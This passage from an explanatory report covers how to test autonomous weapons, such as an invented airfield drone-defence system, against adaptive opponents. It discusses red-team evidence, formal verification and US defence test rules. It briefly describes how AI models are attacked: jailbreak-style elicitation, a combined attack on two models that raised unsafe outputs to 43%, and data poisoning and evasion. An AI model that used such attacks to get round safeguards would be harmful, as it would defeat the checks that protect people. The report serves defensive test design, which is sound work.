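When the opponent fails, the test supports a claim with many more qualifications, such as "One red team, with three commercial drones, public documents, recordings of thirty raids and two weeks to prepare, did not get a drone through this version." *The Illusion of Evaluation* likewise recommends treating red-team results as evidence about the search the team carried out. The claim should state these limits, because a reader who sees only "the red team failed" will probably imagine a stronger team than the one that took part.

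Kaur warns against counting every raid in the campaign as a trial, because an expert who makes a hundred attempts, each based on the last, has run one trial. With $n=1$, the exact form of the rule of three gives an upper limit of 95% on the chance that a campaign succeeds, which is practically useless. Bringing the limit below 10% would take 29 unsuccessful campaigns, each by a different team. Even then, the limit would apply only to teams like those in the test, and an enemy may be better.

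#### Measuring the red team

A failed campaign is more informative if the testers know how good the team is at finding weaknesses. Kaur proposes measuring this with a positive control, a system already known to have the problem. Testers at the airfield could plant a blind spot in a copy of the software and see whether the team finds it.

Let $q_1$ be the chance that a campaign succeeds against a system with a serious weakness, and $q_0$ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. (An acceptable system may still lose the odd raid.) A failed campaign multiplies the odds that the system has a serious weakness by

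$$\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}.$$

In one of Kaur's invented examples, the team has a 90% chance of beating a system with a serious weakness ($q_1$ = 0.9) and a 10% chance of beating one without ($q_0$ = 0.1). If the testers initially put the probability of a serious weakness at 50%, one failed campaign lowers it to 10%. If $q_0$ is 0.85 instead, the probability falls only to 40%, because a team that beats nearly every system gives little information about which ones are weak. Since $q_1$ is the same in both cases, testers also need to know $q_0$ to judge how much a failed campaign should lower their estimate.

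This method is promising, but its inputs are hard to measure. A planted blind spot may be easier to find than a natural one, which would make the team look better than it is. Kaur also acknowledges that $q_0$ is harder to estimate than $q_1$, because testers would need systems they already know to be acceptable.

Testers can also make the opponent stronger than the expected enemy. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests giving red teams full knowledge of the defences, or loosening the defences' thresholds, because a real attacker might put in much more effort than the red team. For the airfield, extra knowledge is the safer advantage because a looser threshold changes the system being tested. A system that tracks more objects might be easier to fool with decoys but harder to beat with a slow drone. The paper also recommends separating the red team from the people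 who build the defences, so they are less likely to share blind spots.

If a red team fails to defeat a system, testers should examine the red team's limits before they credit the system. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), human experts and attack algorithms can consistently get harmful behaviour out of the most advanced AI models. Those models are very different from an airfield defence, but their record, like the Go results, is a reason to suspect that a determined opponent would have found a weakness.

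### Setting an upper limit

A strategy that nobody tried might succeed even if every tested opponent fails, so an upper limit on the opponent's success needs an argument that covers every strategy available to the opponent.

If a problem is small enough, testers can try every possible sequence of actions. If a drone can turn left, turn right or fly straight each second, there are $3^{10}$, or 59,049, possible ten-second flights. In a simulator without randomness, running them all from one starting position finds the exact worst case for that position. Letting the drone react wouldn't change this worst case, because its flight would still be one of the 59,049. But a one-minute flight has $3^{60}$ possibilities, about $4 \times 10^{28}$, too many for any computer to run one by one.

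Formal verification replaces those runs with a mathematical proof about a model of the system. One common approach is to look for a property that is true at the start and remains true after any permitted action and the system's response to it. The property then holds for as long as the raid lasts, whichever permitted actions the opponent takes.

Suppose no interceptor may enter the airfield's corridor where passenger aircraft land. The property could be that every interceptor is far enough from the corridor to stop before entering it. A separate program checks each command and blocks any that would break the property. If the proof is correct, no sequence of decoys can lure an interceptor into the corridor.

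Richard and colleagues include a similar idea, "executable constraints", among the claims they think testers could support. In some of the designs they review, a policy is proved safe before deployment and each action proposed in service is compared with that policy, which takes less work than producing a new proof for every action. They warn that a mission goal in ordinary language is less specific than the property engineers have to prove. At the airfield, "no interceptor enters the corridor" is specific enough to prove, but "the system stops hostile drones" is not, because it depends on how the software decides which objects are hostile.

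They also describe "behavioral contracts", which require a system to follow a rule with at least a stated probability. If that probability is estimated from randomly sampled runs, an opponent who chooses the situations can make the system comply less often than the contract requires.

Physical limits can also provide a bound. If a drone flies no faster than 40 metres a second and the radar detects it 3 kilometres from the fuel store, it needs at least 70 seconds to get within 200 metres of the store. If an interceptor always reaches its target within 50 seconds of detection, the attacker can't win by speed alone. But this argument fails if a hill hides the drone until it is one kilometre away. Since a large enough raid will use up the interceptors, any claim about opponents should also state the largest raid it covers.

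### Repairing a claim

A developer of the base-defence system might write this in an assurance case:

> The base-defence system protects the airfield from small drones. In adversarial testing, it stopped all 300 raids.

If the 300 raids were random draws from a mix of weather, sensor faults and scripted routes in a simulator, the word "adversarial" suggests an opponent that the test didn't include. The claim also lacks a failure rate, a software version, a maximum raid size and any condition that would make it out of date.

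The testers now train an attacker that gets slow drones through version 4.2 in 45 of 100 raids, which rebuts the claim. The developers repair the weakness and release version 4.3, which passes 300 new random runs without a failure. A red team spends two weeks trying to beat it and does not succeed. Engineers also prove that the command checker keeps interceptors out of the passenger corridor. The developers could replace the original claim with three narrower ones.

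| Claim about version 4.3 | Assumptions | Possible defeater | What ends its validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the simulator, it fails in under 1% of raids by up to three drones from the listed mix of conditions (95% confidence) | The runs are independent, and the listed mix matches the site | Many of the 300 runs turn out to be near-copies of each other | New software or sensors, or weather outside the mix |
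| One red team with three commercial drones, public documents, recordings of thirty raids and two weeks did not get a drone through | The team could find a serious weakness, and real attackers have no better access | The same team fails to find the known weakness in version 4.2 | New software, the capture of a unit, or a new type of enemy drone |
| No raid can draw an interceptor into the passenger corridor | The checker receives every command, and position readings are accurate to ten metres | Someone shows that false satellite signals can shift the readings further | A change to the checker, the corridor or the navigation sensors |

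To extend the top claim to the real airfield, the developers would also have to show that the simulated radar performs like the real one. Version 4.2 is still useful as a positive control, as long as nobody tells the red team about the slow drones.

None of these claims means that the system protects the airfield. A commander might still use it, perhaps with extra guards around the fuel store, but would have to do so knowing that nobody has ruled out a better attack.

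Richard and colleagues also favour narrow claims. One of their proposals is a "bounded mission envelope", a claim that people can trust an agent in a particular role and context. They take the idea from self-driving cars, whose developers declare the roads, weather and speeds for which a car is designed. They doubt the idea will transfer easily to command and control, because an enemy's actions are much harder to list in advance than road conditions. Their conclusions come from a review of published methods rather than operational tests, and many of the newer methods remain unproven in military use.

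They also propose measuring how much a system's behaviour varies when testers repeat a task with the same version, tools and starting memory. The airfield testers would need this measurement before comparing versions 4.2 and 4.3, because a small improvement might be no larger than the ordinary variation between runs.

Claims about separate parts may not combine into a claim about the whole system. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which two AI models each gave unsafe outputs less than 3% of the time when attacked separately, but an attacker who used them together got unsafe outputs 43% of the time. The red team should therefore attack the airfield's sensors, software, interceptors and supervisor as one system, even if each did well in its own tests.

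### When a claim expires

A software update is the most obvious reason to end a claim, because it can make a system worse. Among the 50 controllers that Uesato and colleagues compared, reliability did not improve steadily with training, and the latest version wasn't the safest. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026), which tests groups of AI agents under different rules, calls for a new certification after any change to the model, its instructions, its resources or the rules. Its procedure can be reused for a new deployment, but the tests have to be run again.

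This could be hard to keep up with. Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026), in *Software-Defined Defence*, argue that defence software and AI models have to change within days or hours. If the base-defence system is updated every week, a claim based on a two-week red-team campaign will be out of date before the campaign ends. Developers could keep more of their evidence by deciding beforehand which claims remain valid after each kind of small change. A new screen layout for the supervisor, for example, wouldn't affect the proof about the passenger corridor, but it might affect how quickly the supervisor spots a decoy.

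A system that remembers past events can change its behaviour without an update. Suppose the base-defence software learns where birds usually fly and becomes less likely to track objects there. After a few months it will behave differently under the same version number. Richard and colleagues describe one way to detect this by keeping a frozen copy of the system as the testers approved it, occasionally feeding it a sample of live data, and comparing its decisions with those of the system in service.

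Claims about opponents can become outdated even if the system never changes. If the enemy captures an interceptor, or a supervisor's description of the system appears online, an attacker may know more about the system than the red team did.

Someone has to watch for these events. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard record for each defeater that lists the claim it affects, the assumptions behind it, the event that would trigger it, how people will monitor it and what risk remains. Richard and colleagues add that someone should be responsible for each remaining uncertainty. At the airfield, the intelligence officer could be responsible for the assumption about enemy access and report any sign that the enemy has obtained a unit.

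### Using one test to plan another

Suppose a search finds that the base-defence system fails when visibility is between 800 and 850 metres and the north camera is dead. The two conditions might coincide by chance once in several years. The testers can then have an opponent try to bring about the failure deliberately. If an attacker can dazzle the camera with a cheap laser and wait for the right haze, the developers should repair the weakness quickly. If every attempt to disable the camera fails, the assurance case can treat the weakness as a rare accident, with a note of what the opponent was allowed to try.

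An opponent's discovery can guide a search in the same way. If the trained attacker gets through with a slow drone, testers know the weakness exists at one speed and on a few routes. They can then add drone speed to the search to find the speeds at which the system fails. They might learn that it ignores everything below eight metres a second, or only slow drones that fly close to the trees. Developers who know all the conditions that cause the failure are less likely to fix only the attack that worked.

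After the repair, the testers need both methods again, but they can save money by starting with a cheap search to check whether the old region is safe and whether nearby conditions have become worse. Only a version that passes goes to a new opponent, who should be free to leave that region and try something else.

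## What do military test rules require?

US rules require the armed forces to test autonomous weapons against enemy action, but do not specify how skilled, well informed or persistent the test opponent must be. Three documents matter most. Directive 3000.09 sets policy for autonomous weapons. Manual 5000.101 sets procedures for operational testing, which examines whether troops can carry out their missions with a system in realistic conditions. The guidebook on developmental testing gives non-binding advice on earlier tests. The Defense Department revises such documents, so testers should check for a newer version before relying on exact wording.

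### From "ensure" to "sufficient confidence"

The first version of the directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), called for rigorous checks of hardware and software, realistic testing, training and doctrine, and said that together these measures "will ensure" that autonomous weapons function as anticipated against "adaptive adversaries". No test programme could literally ensure this, because even if one red team fails to defeat a weapon after a year of trying, another might succeed.

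The replacement, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires "sufficient confidence" instead and describes adversaries as "taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Both changes make the policy easier to meet, and each has an advantage and a drawback.

Test evidence can support a claim of "sufficient confidence". Testers can report that a trained attacker got through in a given share of raids, or that a red team with stated resources didn't, and officials can decide whether that is good enough. The directive gives no figure, but for weapons that need senior approval it ties the standard of testing to the possible consequences of an unintended engagement or of outsiders interfering with the system. This is sensible, because a missile fired over a town needs stronger evidence than an interceptor that rams drones over empty grass. Without a set figure,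 though, a programme can look at its results first and then decide that they are sufficient, unless someone makes it choose a threshold beforehand.

"Realistic and practicable" usefully rules out opponents with impossible powers, such as one that can produce fog on demand. It might also rule out the football-field-sized printed pattern that Zhang and colleagues thought an attacker might need. But the phrase could cover any countermeasure an enemy could take, or only those an enemy is known to take. The slow drone that the base-defence software mistakes for a bird is cheap and easy to fly, so it qualifies under the first reading. A planner using the second reading could leave it out if no intelligence report mentions it. The directive's glossary defines neither "adaptive adversary" nor "countermeasure".

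The 2023 directive softens the requirement in its policy paragraph but not in its section on testing. That section still gives its aim as "to ensure" that weapons function as anticipated, as the equivalent part of the 2012 version did, and it refers to adaptive adversaries without the policy paragraph's limit on countermeasures. A critic can therefore quote the testing section against a programme manager who relies on the policy paragraph, even though only the policy paragraph sets a standard that anyone could meet.

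The directive also defines "failure" to include loss of function caused by jamming, spoofing, decoys and other enemy actions, so a programme can't dismiss a defeat as the enemy's doing. But it explains "minimizing" failure as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting mission objectives. An interceptor lured by decoys into a passenger aircraft is an unintended engagement, but a system that never fires and lets a slow drone reach the fuel store is not. The requirement to function as anticipated still covers the slow drone, though much of the directive's more detailed language is about weapons that hit the wrong thing.

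### Who reviews the tests?

Under the 2023 directive, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, unless it falls into an exempt category. At the first review, they verify that plans exist for testing under realistic conditions, "including possible adversary actions". At the second, they verify that testing has assessed the weapon's performance under those conditions. In urgent cases, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive these reviews.

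"Possible adversary actions" is a much weaker requirement than an adaptive adversary. A scripted raid with decoys counts as an adversary action, even if the drones would fly the same routes whatever the system did. The officials can demand more, but this checklist item doesn't require them to.

The base-defence system would probably be exempt from the senior review. The directive exempts weapons that defend staffed installations against urgent or massed attacks, provided they engage objects rather than people and an operator can stop an engagement. This system targets drones, and the airfield's supervisor can halt an interception. The exemption covers only the review. The directive's testing requirements apply however the military buys a weapon, and whether or not the Pentagon's test offices oversee it. The armed service would still have to test the system, but the three reviewing officials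 would not have to check the results.

The 2023 text also added a rule about weapons that have already passed a review. A modified version needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or "expected adversarial countermeasures" differ substantially from those the officials approved. The 2012 policy did not list changes in enemy countermeasures as a reason for a new review. However, the new rule is about modified weapons. If an enemy discovers how to beat an approved weapon that hasn't changed, the wording doesn't clearly require a new review, even though the approval rested on assumptions that are now false.

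A separate monitoring duty may fill part of this gap. The service that owns a weapon must monitor for changes in the design or the operational environment that call for further testing. A new enemy tactic could reasonably count as a change in the environment. But the stated purpose of the monitoring is to maintain confidence that the weapon avoids unintended engagements and resists interference, so a tactic that only helps the enemy evade the weapon may not trigger more tests.

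### Updates and repairs

The two versions have similar rules for software changes. The 2012 directive required regression tests, automated where feasible, to check that a change hadn't broken something that used to work. The 2023 directive requires "appropriate" testing to confirm that critical safety features haven't got worse, and tailored tests of any new operating state (a new system status or mode).

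Neither version calls for a new opponent after an update. This is a serious omission, because a repaired system can pass every old test and still have a new weakness, like the simulated runner that Gleave and colleagues retrained. An enemy can also find a new way to exploit a mode that the update did not change.

The newer version does require testing to confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram the autonomy algorithms using new data. The officials who approve fielding must see evidence that this is fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. This requirement suits a changing enemy well because testers can measure how quickly developers respond to surprises without having to predict them. It helps only with weaknesses that software can fix, and Excalibur's dependence on satellite signals apparently wasn't one of them.

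### The manual for operational tests

The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), or Manual 5000.101, is more specific about methods. It calls for testing based on the latest science and gives combinatorial, differential and fuzz testing as examples. Differential testing compares similar systems and treats disagreement as a possible fault, while fuzz testing feeds a system random and unexpected inputs. All three methods are useful for finding errors and none requires an opponent, but the manual doesn't present them as a complete list.

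The manual comes closest to requiring an adaptive opponent in its rules for live-fire evaluation, which assesses how well a system survives attack and how lethal it is. This evaluation must include the "counter-AI techniques" of data poisoning, interrogation, evasion and extraction. Poisoning means tampering with the data used to train or test a model. Interrogation means querying a system to learn about it, and extraction means using AI techniques to retrieve specific information from data. An enemy might use interrogation and extraction to learn how the software behaves before planning a raid.

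Evasion covers any deliberate attempt to deceive an AI system so that it fails at its job. That would include flying a slow drone to look like a bird, or hiding a Marine under a cardboard box. The manual requires evasion attacks but doesn't specify whether the attacker must react to the results, so testers could also meet the requirement with a fixed set of misleading images prepared before they had seen the system.

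Other requirements are worded more weakly. Tests of an AI model "may include" its performance under adversarial attack. The list of what operational testers must evaluate includes safety, human control and cybersecurity, but does not mention an enemy who studies the system.

Much of the manual deals with datasets. Testers have to keep an independent test dataset that shares nothing with the training data and that the developers never see. It should include unfamiliar examples and grow over time. Keeping such a dataset is a strong defence against developers who tune a system to pass its test, and serves much the same purpose as measuring a trained attacker on fresh runs. But even a well-hidden dataset is still a stored set of conditions, so it can't respond to what the developers have built.

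The manual's suggested measures of adequate testing have the same limit. One compares the test data with the training data to see how varied the test data is. Another checks whether the combinations of features found in the operational environment also appear in the test data. This second measure should catch some of the missing interactions that make a simple factor table misleading, but it is a poor guide to what an enemy will do, because an enemy may deliberately look for a combination that almost never occurs by chance.

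The manual's rules on access to data and models would greatly help testers create an opponent for the system. The programme manager must give operational testers access to training data and technical specifications, and the test organisations are to help write contracts that secure access to the models, including their trained parameters. With that material, testers could train an attacker against the real software or give a red team the knowledge an enemy would gain by capturing a unit, though the manual doesn't tell them to do either.

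The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples, and excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and "other advanced types of AI" until test procedures for them mature. It would therefore cover the software that recognises drones in the airfield's camera images, but not a component that had learned by trial and error where to send interceptors. Some of the best evidence that an opponent can find hidden weaknesses also comes from systems the manual excludes, because the robots, Go programs and simulated predators that lost to trained opponents had all learned through reinforcement learning. Directive 3000.09 has no such exclusion, so a weapon that uses reinforcement learning still needs testing, but its testers have less guidance on how to do it.

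### Where the guidebook puts the opponent

The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook has the fullest discussion of opponents and explains why planners find them hard to represent. Data on how enemies would behave in a future war is unavailable, and hostile governments actively mislead US observers about their plans and tactics. Few proven techniques exist for testing whether an autonomous system can detect and counter attempts to exploit its weaknesses. Testers also cannot rely on an operator to notice that something looks wrong, as a pilot might.

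Its section on test coverage nevertheless treats the enemy largely as another source of inputs. It lists weather, terrain, background clutter and friendly forces, then adds that threats and possible enemy actions may bring in "a myriad of additional factors". The total could easily reach billions or trillions of combinations. This is a fair description of the problem's size, but even a complete list of conditions wouldn't show what happens when the enemy chooses its next move after seeing how the system responded to the last one.

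The guidebook matches each testing problem with methods that help to address it. Four of its methods show how it divides the work.

| Method | Safety | Exploitable vulnerabilities | Test coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical test design | Yes | No | Yes |
| Automated boundary search | Yes | No | Yes |
| Adversarial testing | No | Yes | No |
| Testing after fielding, including red teams | No | Yes | Yes |

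This division is partly right, because boundary search is good at covering a large space of conditions and an opponent is good at finding exploitable weaknesses. But the safety column omits adversarial testing, even though an enemy can deliberately cause an accident by luring an interceptor towards the passenger corridor. A planner who followed the coverage column could judge a test programme adequate before fielding even if it never included an opponent.

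The methods also differ in legal force. According to the Department of Defense, its regulations require scientific test and analysis techniques, which include design of experiments. The guidebook only recommends adversarial testing, which "may not apply to every autonomy program". A programme short of money is therefore likely to keep the required techniques and drop adversarial testing.

The section on adversarial testing recommends attacks that change as testers learn, but sets no minimum for the opponent's knowledge, practice or freedom of action. It also warns about the cost, including extra copies of a system to replace those worn out by repeated attacks. Its only suggested reading is the paper by Tuncali and colleagues, whose methods don't need an opponent. The Range Adversarial Planning Tool appears under boundary testing, where it belongs. Someone who read only the titles could easily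 think both are ways to simulate an enemy.

The guidebook also recommends assurance cases and advises testers to write down possible defeaters and answer them. Programmes could list as a defeater that no opponent has tried to beat the latest version, but the section doesn't recommend describing the opponent used to test each claim.

The guidebook says that certification can rest on weaker evidence if the system carries a validated runtime assurance manager, which is software that blocks unacceptable decisions. A programme should relax its evidence only for the claims that this software enforces. For example, the airfield's command checker can stop an interceptor from entering the passenger corridor, so testers may reasonably need fewer runs to support that claim. The checker does not help when the system fails to respond to a slow drone, because there is no command to block.

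The advice on testing after fielding is better suited to systems that face adaptive enemies. The guidebook states that complete testing before deployment is often impossible and recommends dedicated red teams that keep trying to exploit the fielded system. These teams could study months of real operations, much as an enemy would.

### Does any rule say how adaptive the opponent must be?

Neither Directive 3000.09 nor Manual 5000.101 explicitly requires testing against an opponent that learns from earlier attempts. The directive requires weapons to work against adaptive adversaries but doesn't define them. The manual requires certain kinds of attack but doesn't specify whether the attacker must learn, and any stricter requirement would have to come from the companion instructions and manuals it refers testers to. The guidebook describes an opponent that learns, but only as advice.

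International commitments are even more general. The Department of Defense counts 58 countries that have endorsed a 2023 political declaration on the military use of AI and autonomy. They include the United States, the United Kingdom and France, but not Russia or China. According to the guidebook's summary, the declaration calls for appropriate and rigorous testing within a system's defined uses throughout its life. The summary includes no standard for test opponents.

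The base-defence programme could therefore largely satisfy the US documents without anyone watching the system and working out how to beat it. It could fly scripted raids with decoys and jamming, run a covering array in simulation and show the camera software a stored set of deceptive images. The directive also requires iterative cyber testing, so some testers would probably adapt their attacks on the computer network, but nobody would have to adapt the drone raids. The directive doesn't define an adaptive adversary, so the programme's staff could dispute any objection that these tests lack one.

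There are good reasons not to require the same level of adaptation in every test. The directive covers everything from guided munitions to armed vehicles, and an enemy may see one weapon every night and another once in a war. Two weeks and thirty recordings for every red team would be too little for some systems and wasteful for others. Programmes would also tend to treat any required minimum as the target.

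A rule could instead require every test plan to state what the opponent may do, what it knows, how much practice it gets and whether it may try again after a repair. Someone outside the programme could then judge whether those limits match the expected enemy. The Pentagon's operational test office already approves test plans for major programmes, so the department would only need to add these items to the office's checks. Smaller programmes would need another reviewer with no stake in the schedule. In Millennium Challenge, the people who restricted the opposing force also had to finish the exercise on time.
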